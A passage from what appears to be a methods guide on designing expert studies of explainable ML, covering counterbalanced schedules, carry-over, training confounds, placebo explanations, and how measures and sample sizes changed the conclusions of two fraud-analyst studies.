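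The comparison of timings has the same weakness. Kraft and colleagues found that a later check improved on the model's counts about four times as much as help from the start did, but they tested the two timings on different patients.

One advantage of keeping the recordings fixed was that all eight scorers marked the same two by hand, so the researchers could build the consensus and measure how much the scorers agreed with each other. They agreed barely more than they would have by chance. Rotating the recordings would have given the researchers hand scoring of all four, but from only four people each.

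### Rotating cases through the conditions

Rotation is easiest with short cases. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), 15 readers in each clinical scenario shared 45 cases. Each reader judged three cases unaided, three with help from the language model DeepSeek and three with a purpose-built agent. Three different readers judged each case, one under each condition, so a hard case counted equally against all three conditions. The readers had two weeks for their nine cases, to limit fatigue.

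A sleep scorer can manage only about four recordings in a study, which leaves one for each of the four conditions. The team also has to decide the order of the conditions. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) used all six possible orders of three types of explanation, with five participants for each order and 30 in total. Four conditions have 24 possible orders, far too many for eight experts to cover.

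Randomising the order, as Kraft and colleagues did, prevents deliberate favouritism but can easily leave a small study unbalanced. With four conditions and eight scorers, there is a 38% chance that at least one condition never comes last for any scorer, so its scores are never affected by end-of-day tiredness.

A Graeco-Latin square avoids this by balancing conditions, recordings and positions together. For the sleep study, the team would build it as follows:

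1. Label the conditions A (later check, no explanations), B (later check, explanations), C (from the start, no explanations) and D (from the start, explanations). Number the recordings 1 to 4.
2. Write four rows of letters, one per scorer, so that each letter appears once in every row and once in every column.
3. Add the recording numbers under the same rule, and make sure that each letter meets each number exactly once.
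4. Repeat the four rows for scorers 5 to 8, but swap the second and third sessions.
5. Draw lots to decide which scorer gets which row and which recording gets which number.

| Scorer | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | B2 | C3 | D4 |
| 2 | B3 | A4 | D1 | C2 |
| 3 | C4 | D3 | A2 | B1 |
| 4 | D2 | C1 | B4 | A3 |
| 5 | A1 | C3 | B2 | D4 |
| 6 | B3 | D1 | A4 | C2 |
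| 7 | C4 | A2 | D3 | B1 |
| 8 | D2 | B4 | C1 | A3 |

Scorer 1 starts with recording 1 as a later check without explanations, then checks recording 2 with explanations, and so on. Every scorer works with each condition and each recording once. Every condition is paired with each recording twice and comes in each position twice. Because of the swap in step 4, each condition also comes directly after each of the others twice, which a single four-by-four Graeco-Latin square can't achieve.

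Suppose explanations have no effect, and scorers' F1 averages 0.50, 0.54, 0.58 and 0.62 on recordings 1 to 4. If the two conditions with explanations always get recordings 3 and 4, explanations appear to raise F1 from 0.52 to 0.60. In the square, every condition averages 0.56. The square also balances the model's accuracy across conditions, so the team can compare the scorers' F1 directly.

However, NIST's *Hyper-Graeco-Latin square designs* points out that designs of this family need the same number of levels for every factor, so a fifth condition would require a fifth recording and a fifth session. No Graeco-Latin square exists for six conditions. If a scorer drops out halfway, the balance is lost unless a replacement works through the same row from the beginning.

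The square also can't show much about whether explanations help more with some patients than with others. If they help only with very restless sleepers, the only evidence comes from the two scorers assigned to each combination of condition and recording. Even for the overall effect, a study with eight people can detect only large differences.

If four sessions are too many, each expert can see just some of the techniques. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) had three ways of explaining individual predictions and showed each participant two of them, chosen at random, to avoid overloading people. A team with nine experts could give each of the three possible pairs to three people, so that six would try each technique. But only three people would try both techniques in any pair, and the rest of the comparison would depend on differences between people.

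### What experts learn and keep

Rotating the order of techniques deals well with practice and tiredness, but less well with what experts learn about the model. An explanation can teach an expert something that remains useful after the explanation is gone. A week's break lets tiredness pass, but the expert still knows what the model relies on.

This probably happened in the sleep study. Six of the eight scorers could name patterns behind the model's suggestions, such as a rise in heart rate or leg movements, and half said the explanations had given them new insights. A scorer who had learned these patterns could use them in later sessions without explanations. One reported wondering in those sessions why the model might have marked a particular event.

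In the square above, 10 of the 16 sessions without explanations come after the scorer has seen explanations. Suppose explanations add 0.06 to F1 while they are on the screen, and scorers keep 0.04 of that afterwards because they learned from the explanations. The sessions without explanations then gain 0.025 on average (0.04 × 10/16), so the study measures a benefit of 0.035 instead of 0.06.

Carry-over can also mislead people. Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026), in *Transferable XAI*, warn that people may apply what they learned from one explanation to a related model where it no longer holds. In their example, one model predicts heart disease and another predicts diabetes. Body mass index affects both risks at the same rate, but chest pain is a stronger sign of heart disease. If a study tests two techniques on different models, the second technique could therefore do badly because of what participants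 learned from the first.

Trust in the model also carries over from one condition to the next. In their last session, which had no explanations, one of the sleep scorers checked only the events the model had flagged and finished in five minutes. The model did well on that recording, so this scorer had the best count of all eight scorers in that condition. Someone who had started with this condition would probably have been more careful.

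Balancing the order of conditions doesn't fully remove order effects, even in a large study. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) combined a square with rotated orders to produce 16 schedules for its 122 participants, but reports that some sequences remained unbalanced. A comparison with fraud analysts ran its conditions in a fixed sequence, which is worse because what participants learn always benefits the later conditions.

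A team can at least check for carry-over by looking only at the first sessions, before anyone has learned from another condition. In the square, four scorers start with explanations and four without. This comparison is tiny and between different people, but if it shows a much larger benefit than the full data, the team should suspect that scorers carried knowledge from the explanations into later sessions without them. If a technique is mainly meant to teach, it is better to give each person only one condition. Sixt and colleagues did this with their invented animals, but they had 240 participants to divide among three displays.

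### Time and space on the screen

The sleep scorers spent a median of 66 minutes on the later check with explanations and 38 minutes without. If they did score better with explanations, either the explanations or the extra half-hour may have been the reason. The instructions required scorers to engage with the explanations, so they might choose to spend less time on them at work. Kraft and colleagues also noticed that scorers sped up once they were familiar with the first few explanations.

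Setting the same time limit for every case favours displays that people can read at a glance, while unlimited time favours detailed ones. The fairest arrangement is usually the one closest to the job. For example, a radiologist might get an hour for 30 X-rays and be free to spend ten seconds on one and five minutes on another. An explanation that takes a long time to read then leaves less time for the other X-rays, so it has to help enough to make up for that.

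Displays can also differ in how much they show. Sixt and colleagues used 50 images for each of their techniques so that everyone got the same amount of visual information. This works when all the displays are images, though 50 images in a sorted grid may still be easier to take in than 50 that change gradually along a row. A chart and a paragraph have no common unit, so the team can instead time a few experts in a pilot and trim the slower display until both take about as long to read. People who know the technique well should decide what to cut, because others could remove the part that makes it useful.

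### Equal training time or equal competence

Some techniques are harder to learn than others. Suppose a team compares SHAP charts with sets of similar past transactions and gives fraud analysts 20 minutes of training on each. Afterwards, 90% of the analysts understand the similar transactions but only half understand the charts. Similar transactions raise accuracy by 5 percentage points for analysts who understand them, and charts by 8. Analysts who don't understand a display gain nothing from it. The average gain is therefore 4.5 points from similar transactions and 4 from charts. If the team had kept training the analysts until everyone understood both displays, the average gain would have been 5 points from similar transactions and 8 from charts.

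Both results are correct, but they apply to different workplaces. Equal training time is the fairer test for a firm that hires temporary staff and trains them in a morning, while equal competence is fairer for permanent staff who will use the display every day for years. An analyst who handles 60 transactions a day would make about nine more correct decisions a week with charts than with similar transactions, enough to justify another hour of training.

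Equal training time doesn't prepare participants equally, because they arrive with different experience. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a within-subject study of 16 clinicians, the senior clinicians often reported less previous use of AI decision support than the junior ones. A short training session could therefore make a technique look unsuited to senior doctors when they only needed another half-hour of training.

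Training participants to equal competence requires a test, and their own opinion of their understanding isn't a good one. Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring both what people think they understand and what they actually understand, before and after they see explanations. All eight sleep scorers said the explanations were completely understandable. One of them also thought the model had marked 95% of arousals correctly. Kraft and colleagues regard this as misplaced trust because this scorer's results were among the poorest. A better test would show scorers a few of the model's suggestions, some of them wrong, and ask which signal the model had relied on for each one and whether to accept it.

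The choice of practice cases also matters. Kraft and colleagues trained their scorers on the recording where the model did best, with an F1 of 0.85 over the whole night. This makes it easier to learn how the system works, but it may also have led scorers to expect the model to do better on the other recordings than it did.

If the team trains everyone to a standard, some people may never reach it, and excluding them would leave only the most able users in the results for the harder technique. The team should instead cap the training at, say, an hour and include everyone, whether or not they reached the standard. Longer training also gives analysts more practice at spotting fraud, so the team can have them work through the same number of practice transactions for each technique.

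If a team has the time, it can compare the techniques in one study both after brief training and once most people have learned them. It gives everyone 20 minutes of training on a technique, tests them and has them judge a first set of transactions. Those who failed the test then continue training up to the cap, and everyone judges a second set, with the transactions rotated between the two sets. Practice also improves results on the second set, but it does so for both techniques. The firm can see from the minutes each person needed to pass how much training time the better result would take.

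## How measures and control conditions can reverse a result

Even when a team keeps cases, order and training equal, its conclusion can depend on how it scores decisions and what it compares the explanations with. Two studies of fraud detection, for example, involved the same three professional analysts, the same online retailer, the same fraud model and the same three interpretability techniques. In 2021 the researchers reported that analysts were more accurate with explanations than with the model's score alone. In 2024 a team that included four of the same researchers reported no evidence that explanations helped.

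### The 2021 study

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) worked with a retailer whose model scores every transaction for fraud risk. Analysts review the transactions the model is unsure about, and in the study they could accept or decline each one. They judged 200 with only the transaction data, then 200 with the model's score as well, and then 300 with each of three kinds of explanation added to the data and score.

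The explanations came from LIME and from two attribution methods for models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP) and TreeInterpreter. Each display listed the six features with the largest contributions, in red if they pointed towards fraud and in green if they pointed away from it. The format was the same for all three techniques, but the content differed, and LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5% of their listed features.

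| What analysts saw | Frauds caught | Legitimate transactions declined | Accuracy | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 35.9% | 15.7% | 62.0% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 25.0% | 19.6% | 51.0% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 27.0% | 10.1% | 58.6% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 25.6% | 12.7% | 56.5% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 31.1% | 12.0% | 59.7% | 45.7 |

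The score made analysts faster but lowered their accuracy by 11 points, and the explanations recovered between half and four-fifths of that loss. Jesus and colleagues would have seen only a gain from explanations if they had left out the data-only stage, and only a loss if they had left out the score-only stage.

The gain over the score alone was not statistically significant, even at the researchers' threshold of 0.10, which is looser than the usual 0.05. The 2024 paper describes the gain as significant, which makes the two studies' results look more different than they are.

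### How the share of fraud affects accuracy

Jesus and colleagues selected transactions so that half were fraudulent. In the retailer's real review queue, the share is about 15%. This base rate matters because accuracy is an average of two success rates, weighted by how common each kind of case is:

accuracy = (share of fraud × frauds caught) + (share of legitimate transactions × legitimate transactions accepted)

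Analysts who saw only the data caught 35.9% of frauds and accepted 84.3% of legitimate transactions, while those who used TreeSHAP caught 31.1% and accepted 88.0%. If half of the transactions are fraudulent, accuracy is 60.1% with data only and 59.5% with TreeSHAP. If 15% are fraudulent, the same catch and acceptance rates give 77.0% with data only and 79.5% with TreeSHAP. LIME and TreeInterpreter also overtake data only, at 80.5% and 78.1%. The order reverses because explanations made analysts less likely to decline a legitimate transaction, which affects accuracy more when most transactions are legitimate.

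This calculation assumes that analysts would catch the same share of frauds if fraud were rarer. That is doubtful, because they may work differently when they see a fraud every few minutes.

Even small differences in the share of fraudulent transactions can affect a comparison. The published rates imply that 46% of the transactions were fraudulent in the data-only condition and 53% in the condition with the score. The analysts missed most frauds in every condition, so the higher share of fraud would by itself have lowered accuracy with the score. If half the transactions had been fraudulent in both conditions, accuracy would have been 7.4 points lower with the score instead of 11 points lower.

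### Percent Dollar Regret

The 2024 study, by Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, restored the 15% base rate and replaced accuracy as the main measure. Accuracy counts a missed $2,000 fraud the same as a wrongly declined $10 sale. Percent Dollar Regret instead measures how much revenue the retailer loses through wrong decisions, as a share of what it would have earned if every decision had been right:

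regret = [(β + δλ) × value of legitimate sales declined + α × value of frauds accepted] ÷ [(1 + λ) × value of all legitimate sales]

- λ is the customer's expected future business, as a multiple of the current sale. The researchers set it at 3, so a legitimate $100 sale is worth $400 in all.
- β is the chance that a customer whose payment is declined doesn't complete the purchase another way. They set it at 0.5.
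- δ is the chance that the customer never comes back. They set it at 0.1, so declining a legitimate sale costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times its value.
- α is the cost of accepting a fraud. It covers the refund, the lost item, the card company's charges and the risk of attracting more fraud. They set it at 3 times the value of the transaction. (The paper gives −3, which treats the cost as negative revenue, but it has to enter this formula as a positive loss.)

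A missed fraud therefore costs 3.75 times as much as a declined sale of the same value. Correctly declining a fraud neither earns nor loses anything.

Suppose an analyst judges four transactions, first with the score alone and then, in a parallel world, with an explanation as well.

| Transaction | Score alone | Loss | Score and explanation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate, $90 | Declines | 0.8 × $90 = $72 | Accepts | $0 |
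| Legitimate, $60 | Declines | 0.8 × $60 = $48 | Accepts | $0 |
| Legitimate, $50 | Accepts | $0 | Accepts | $0 |
| Fraud, $40 | Declines | $0 | Accepts | 3 × $40 = $120 |
| Total | 2 of 4 correct | $120 | 3 of 4 correct | $120 |

The three legitimate sales are worth 4 × $200 = $800, so regret is $120 ÷ $800 = 15% both times, although accuracy rises from 50% to 75%. If the fraud had been for $80, regret with the explanation would have doubled to 30%, and accuracy would still have been 75%.

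As with displays A and B earlier, the ranking depends on the payoff, so the source of the payoff values matters. Amarasinghe and colleagues based these values on data analysis and on consulting the analysts after the experiment. Fixing them beforehand would have been more convincing, but the team reports that its findings held when it varied them.

### The 2024 results

The researchers also let analysts escalate a suspicious transaction to a senior colleague, as they can at work. They assumed that the colleague always decides correctly but takes ten minutes, and added that to the decision time. The study had seven conditions with 500 transactions each. Two used placebo explanations, which look like explanations but carry random or irrelevant content.

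| What analysts saw | Regret | Seconds per case | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
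| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

Of the seven techniques, LIME had the best accuracy and the worst regret. The differences were not significant, so we can't conclude much about LIME from this result, but it shows how easily the choice of measure can change a ranking.

The score raised accuracy by 5.6 points (p = 0.03) but did not clearly improve regret. Analysts with the score declined fewer legitimate transactions than those without it (12.0% versus 18.7%), but they caught almost the same share of frauds, and missed frauds make up most of the regret.

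An analyst who accepted every transaction would have been about 85% accurate, which is higher than in any of the seven conditions. But if frauds and legitimate sales had the same average value, her regret would have been about 13%, worse than in any condition. Judging the analysts by accuracy alone would therefore have rewarded them for not looking for fraud.

Analysts did not do significantly better on regret, accuracy or escalations with any of the three techniques than with the score alone. TreeSHAP made them about 16 seconds slower per case (p = 0.01), and TreeInterpreter about 14 seconds slower (p = 0.03). A retailer that pays analysts by the hour loses money on explanations that slow them down without improving their decisions.

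Much of the variation in decision times comes from the assumption that each escalation takes ten minutes. Based on the escalation rates, this adds about 35 seconds per case with data only and 13 with the score. Without that time, the average would be about 44 seconds with data only and 38 with the score, so roughly 22 of the 28 seconds that the score appears to save come from fewer escalations. The average would be about 48 seconds with TreeSHAP, and 49 and 53 with the two placebos. Analysts may therefore slow down just because they have something extra to read.

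### What each condition isolates

The incremental effect of an explanation is what it adds beyond the model's prediction shown alone. To measure it, a team needs a score-only condition. Each of the other conditions answers a different question:

| Comparison | What it measures | Accuracy in the 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Score against data only | The effect of the prediction | 82.2% − 76.6% = +5.6 points |
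| TreeSHAP against score | The incremental effect of the explanation | 81.9% − 82.2% = −0.3 points |
| TreeSHAP against data only | The prediction and explanation together | 81.9% − 76.6% = +5.3 points |
| TreeSHAP against random features | The effect of TreeSHAP's choice of features | 81.9% − 82.7% = −0.8 points |

As with the neurosurgeons' saliency maps, the combined gain came from the prediction.

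The two placebos test slightly different things. The random condition listed features picked by chance, some of which could still be useful. For example, an analyst shown the billing address might notice that it doesn't match the delivery address. The irrelevant condition listed details that are practically useless to an analyst, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp or the last two digits of an IP address. If random features had helped and irrelevant ones had not, the likely reason would be that any pointer to real data is useful. If both had helped, the analysts might have paid more attention because there was an explanation to look at.

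A good placebo should be hard to recognise, like a pill that looks like the drug being tested, but a professional fraud analyst can see that the seconds in a timestamp are useless. The analysts evidently noticed that something was wrong. They rated the available information much lower in both placebo conditions than with data only, even though the placebo conditions gave them the same data plus the score.

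*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested written explanations of a model's predictions against a more convincing placebo, an explanation generated for a different case. The placebo has the right style and plausible reasons, so readers can only tell that it doesn't belong by comparing it with the case. Accuracy was 45.0% without a written explanation, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with the placebo, and the differences were well within chance.

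*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports image experiments that used a saliency map marking whatever stands out in the picture, regardless of the model. Participants saw the model's prediction alone, with a real explanation, or with this uninformative map. The map controls for the possibility that any explanation makes people more engaged in the task.

### Confidence and performance

In the 2021 study, analysts rated the explanations but did not answer comparable questions in the other stages, so the ratings could not show whether explanations made them feel better informed than the score did. Amarasinghe and colleagues asked the same questions in all seven conditions. Analysts said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with data only and 24% with the score. With explanations, the share rose by more than another ten points (p < 0.001), although their decisions were no better.

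Practice could explain part of this, since the analysts saw the data-only condition first and the explanations later. But confidence fell back to about the score-only level with the placebos, which came last. Analysts seem to have reacted to whether the listed features made sense. That is reasonable, but whether the features made sense did not indicate how well the analysts were deciding.

*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a study in which participants did a simplified version of matching submitted papers to reviewers. Those who saw text highlighted by general-purpose techniques became more confident, and most believed the highlights helped, but they made significantly worse decisions than people who saw only the model's prediction. A method built for the task, which highlighted similar sentences in the two documents, did improve participants'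 decisions.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, real explanations significantly raised confidence compared with no written explanation (p = 0.002). Placebo explanations, which described the wrong case, also raised it, but not quite significantly (p = 0.051). Confidence did not differ significantly between the real and placebo explanations, so a team that measured only confidence could have recommended the placebo.

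*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) extends the worry to satisfaction. It tests the hypothesis that people will be more satisfied with almost any explanation than with none, unless it is obviously false. If so, a control group without explanations is far too easy to beat on satisfaction, and the team should use a placebo or a rival technique instead. But the fraud analysts rated the placebos low, which suggests at least that experts don't welcome every explanation.

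### How much the second study overturns

Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that seemingly trivial design choices can produce misleading results. The published figures allow a rough check of a stronger claim, that the real base rate and the better measure made the benefit of explanations disappear.

Suppose the analysts in 2021 had faced 15% fraud, behaved the same way, and been judged by regret, with all transactions of equal value. Their regret would have been about 13.8% with the score alone, 12.4% with TreeInterpreter, 11.7% with LIME and 11.5% with TreeSHAP. Explanations would still have looked better than the score alone, so recalculating the 2021 results with a different base rate and measure is not enough to produce the 2024 result.

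The biggest difference was in how well analysts did with the score alone. They caught 25% of frauds and declined 20% of legitimate transactions in 2021, compared with 49% and 12% in 2024. The better results in 2024 left much less room for explanations to improve their decisions. The realistic mix of cases may have made their usual habits work better, or being able to escalate the hardest transactions may have helped. The analysts also had more experience of the experiment by then. Some of the difference could also be chance, since the 2021 score-only stage had only 200 transactions.

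The two studies differed in all these ways at once, so the reversal can't be attributed to any single change. Finding out which one mattered would require varying them separately, for instance by giving analysts the same transactions with and without the option to escalate. That would be a lot to ask of three people who, as Chen and Talwalkar mention, were taking time away from their regular work.

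The 2024 study also ran its conditions in a fixed order: data only, then the score, then the explanations, starting with TreeSHAP and ending with the placebos. Some of the score's apparent benefit may therefore come from practice. The slowdown with explanations is harder to dismiss, because practice should have made analysts faster by then, although fatigue or an unfamiliar display could have slowed them. The comparison between TreeSHAP and the placebos is the weakest because, as the researchers point out, analysts could have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by the end.

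Finding no effect also doesn't prove there is none. With TreeSHAP, accuracy was 0.3 points lower than with the score alone, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from roughly −5 to +4.5 points if each transaction counts as independent. That interval includes a four-point gain, which a retailer might well pay for. The real uncertainty about other analysts is larger, because only three took part.

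The techniques may also lead analysts to miss more frauds. Analysts caught about 39% of frauds with the three techniques combined and 49% with the score. But each condition had only about 75 frauds, so the interval for that difference runs from about −23 to +3 percentage points.

Regret is even less precise, because a few large transactions can largely determine it. If the 425 or so legitimate transactions in a condition averaged $100, they would be worth $170,000, counting future business. One missed fraud of $2,000 would cost $6,000 and add 3.5 points to regret, more than the gap between the best and worst of the seven conditions. A team that uses regret should try to give each condition a similar spread of transaction values, or rotate the transactions through the conditions.

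*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) includes a check that involved no analysts. Researchers trained machine-learning models to predict fraud from the information in each display and found no difference in how predictive the three techniques were. This makes it less surprising that analysts did about equally well with all three. The check can't show whether analysts use the information well or whether one display saves them effort.

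Chen and Talwalkar, who both worked on the 2024 study, go too far when they conclude from it and the reviewer-matching experiment that existing explanation methods "are not useful for decision-making". The fraud study is good evidence against assuming that a list of six features will help analysts who already have the data and a score. In interviews afterwards, the analysts said they wanted to know how the highlighted features related to past decisions, and wanted the interface to use the explanations to direct them to the relevant data.

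### The anaesthesiology study

One of the best-known expert studies in the field had no score-only condition. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017; published in a journal in 2018) tested Prescience, a system that predicts whether a patient's blood oxygen will fall too low and shows which factors raise or lower the risk. Five anaesthesiologists looked at recorded operations and estimated each patient's risk, with Prescience for about half of the cases and without it for the rest.

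The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a doctor gave a higher risk to a patient whose oxygen later fell than to one whose oxygen did not. Guessing would score 0.50 and a perfect ranking 1.

| Prediction | Doctors alone | Doctors with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery, for the whole operation (198 cases) | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| During surgery, for the next five minutes (523 cases) | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

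The improvement with Prescience was large and highly significant for both tasks. But Prescience showed doctors the predicted risk and the explanation together, and the other condition showed them neither. A doctor who ignored the explanation and copied the predicted risk would have scored 0.83 on the first task, higher than the doctors scored with the full system.

The explanation would have raised doctors' score by 0.06 if they had scored 0.70 with the number alone, but lowered it by 0.04 if they had scored 0.80. The published results are compatible with both. The figures for Prescience alone can't show whether the explanation helped, because they don't show how much doctors would trust the number without one. Explanations might have persuaded sceptical doctors to use the prediction, or given them reasons to deviate from it. Lundberg and colleagues found that when doctors deviated from the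 system's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right.

Their results support the claim that the whole system helps anaesthesiologists predict low oxygen in recorded cases. But as Amarasinghe and colleagues point out, the results don't show that the explanations themselves helped.

In Lundberg and colleagues' study, bad outcomes also made up about half of the cases before surgery and a third of those during it, a much higher share than doctors normally see. This matters less than in the 2021 fraud study, because AUC compares a patient who had a bad outcome with one who didn't, so it doesn't depend directly on how common bad outcomes are. AUC also doesn't account for how serious each kind of error is.

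### Control conditions in recent studies

Prediction-only conditions are now fairly common in expert studies. Kraft and colleagues, the GPT-4 study and *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* all included one. The last found that adding explanations to predictions had a significant effect (p = 0.013).

Results from such comparisons are mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, covers 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two.

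*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a way to measure an explanation's incremental effect on every case. Participants answered after seeing the prediction and again after seeing the explanation. When the prediction was right, accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%, and when it was wrong, accuracy stayed at 33.7%. This design needs fewer cases than separate conditions do, which helps when experts are scarce. However, people may be reluctant to change an answer they have just given, so the design could underestimate the effect of an explanation shown together with the prediction.

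Some recent work still compares the full display with no help at all. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* compares clinicians' accuracy with and without the copilot. Among the eight clinicians, accuracy was 10 points higher with the copilot, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.62). A larger study of the same design couldn't have separated the effect of the prediction from that of the explanation. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which tests language models as substitutes for human participants, also uses a no-help control, and its researchers acknowledge that it measures the combined effect of advice and explanation. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* still lists prediction alone against prediction plus explanation among the comparisons future studies should make.

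Placebo explanations seem to be much rarer in studies with experts. Neither Kraft and colleagues nor the researchers in the GPT-4 study used them. Recent examples mostly involve other kinds of task. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), for instance, people learned to choose the best age to claim a US Social Security pension with no explanations, placebo explanations or explanations they could act on.

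A team with few experts may reasonably leave out a placebo condition. If explanations do no better than the score alone, a placebo would add little. If they do better, the team knows that the display helps, but not whether its content is the reason. That may be enough for a hospital choosing software, but researchers who want to claim that one technique explains a model better than another need to know whether the content made the difference. They could run the placebo afterwards, with new cases, and only for the technique that performed best.

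## What a handful of experts can show statistically

The 2024 fraud study collected 3,500 decisions from only three analysts. If TreeSHAP happened to suit those three badly, another 3,500 decisions from them would have measured that effect more precisely, but would not have shown whether it applied to other analysts.

An expert study samples both experts and cases, and a different sample of either could have changed the result. Cases are usually easier to get than experts, so teams tend to have a few experts work through many cases, which helps only up to a point.

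### The variance formula

Suppose k experts each judge the same n cases twice, once with each of two displays, and the team averages the difference in accuracy. The variance of that average measures how much it would change if the team repeated the study with new experts and new cases:

variance = V(expert)/k + V(case)/n + V(rest)/(kn)

Each V is the variance of the difference that comes from one source:

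- V(expert) is large if the display helps some experts much more than others.
- V(case) is large if the display helps with some cases much more than others. A heatmap might make one fracture obvious and draw attention away from another.
- V(rest) covers everything else, including slips of attention and displays that suit one expert on one particular case.

The square root of the total is the standard error, roughly how far the study's result will typically be from the true average. The formula follows from *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017), a review that gives similar formulas for 15 designs.

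Adding cases shrinks the second and third terms but leaves the first unchanged. Suppose the benefit of a display varies between fraud analysts with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so V(expert) is 25. With three analysts, the first term is 25/3 = 8.3, so the standard error is at least 2.9 points however many transactions they judge.

With three analysts, the 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the result, compared with about two in a large sample, because the team has to estimate the spread between analysts from only three people. If their results have a standard deviation of 5, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 2.6 to 31. The 95% interval for the result is then about ±12 points. With twelve analysts, the standard error could fall to 1.4 and the interval to about ±3 points.

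The next table adds the other two terms. It assumes that the benefit has a standard deviation of 20 points across transactions, so V(case) is 400. It also assumes that V(rest) is 2,400, which is plausible when analysts are right about 80% of the time.

| Standard error, in points | 100 cases | 300 cases | 1,000 cases | Unlimited cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 analysts | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
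| 8 analysts | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 12 analysts | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited analysts | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 |

Twelve analysts with 100 transactions give a slightly more precise result than three analysts with an unlimited number.

The bottom row shows that having too few cases also limits what a study can detect. Judd and colleagues write that a small set of faces or words can keep the chance of detecting an effect well below 100% even with many participants, though many psychologists expect that enough participants will guarantee a conclusive study. They cite a meta-analysis in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 people for them to judge. Expert studies usually have too few participants instead, but the sleep-scoring study had too few of both, with eight scorers and one recording per condition.

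When a study's numbers of experts and cases differ greatly, Judd and colleagues advise adding to the smaller sample, provided that experts and cases vary about equally. For example, if a team has 10 experts and 300 cases, adding 10 experts will generally help far more than adding 10 cases.

### Which experts the interval covers

The formula treats the experts as a random sample from a larger group. Few teams draw their experts at random, so the interval applies only to people who could just as easily have taken part, such as other analysts at similar firms who would also have agreed. The interval doesn't account for bias from refusals and dropouts.

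A team can reduce V(expert) by recruiting people who resemble each other, such as analysts trained by the same manager. This narrows the interval, but as Judd and colleagues warn, the result will apply only to people like those in the study.

The group of interest is sometimes small enough to test in full. If a retailer employs three fraud analysts, tests all three and only wants to know whether a display helps them, the first term disappears. If it employs twelve and tests six chosen at random, the first term halves, because half of the group has been tested. With a V(expert) of 25, this lowers the smallest possible standard error from 2.0 points to 1.4.

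### How to divide the work

Suppose a team can afford 600 judgements, with every transaction judged under both displays. Using the same variances as before, it has at least three options:

| Arrangement | Different transactions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 analysts judge the same 100 transactions | 100 | 4.5 points |
| 12 analysts judge the same 25 transactions | 25 | 5.1 points |
| 12 analysts judge 25 transactions each, all different | 300 | 3.4 points |

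Recruiting more analysts makes the result less precise if they all share a small set of transactions. Giving each analyst a separate set is much better, and Judd and colleagues show that this holds generally when the number of responses per person stays the same. Separate sets are easy to provide for fraud, since a retailer has thousands of past transactions, but harder for X-rays with a confirmed diagnosis. Judd and colleagues suggest a compromise for such situations. If 30 people can each judge 15 cases, the team can split them into three groups of ten and give each group a different 15 cases. This takes 45 cases, compared with 15 if everyone shared one set and 450 if everyone had their own.

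All this assumes that experts judge every case under both displays. If the team instead rotates the cases, so that each expert sees every case once, half with each display, the first two terms in Judd and colleagues' formulas stay the same. The third at least doubles, because there are half as many judgements and an expert's particular trouble with a particular case no longer cancels out.

This problem can be large. Judd and colleagues cite a study in which 31 people rated the attractiveness of 60 faces. Individual tastes for particular faces accounted for 33% of the variation in ratings, more than differences between faces (26%) or between raters (15%). Fraud analysts presumably disagree less about fraud than people do about attractiveness, but an analyst who used to work in travel may still be unusually good at judging cases that involve airline tickets.

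If V(rest) doubles to 4,800, the standard error is 3.2 points when twelve analysts each judge 100 transactions once, compared with 2.8 when they judge them all twice. Judging once halves the work and loses only a little precision. If the analysts use the time saved to judge another 100 transactions, the standard error falls to 2.5, so judging new transactions is a better use of their time than repeating judgements.

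The comparison is much less precise if each analyst uses only one display, because differences in general skill no longer cancel out. If accuracy with a given display varies between analysts with a standard deviation of 8 points, the difference between two groups of six has a standard error of at least 4.6 points. If all twelve analysts use both displays, the standard error can be as low as 1.4 points.

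### What happens when a team ignores one sample

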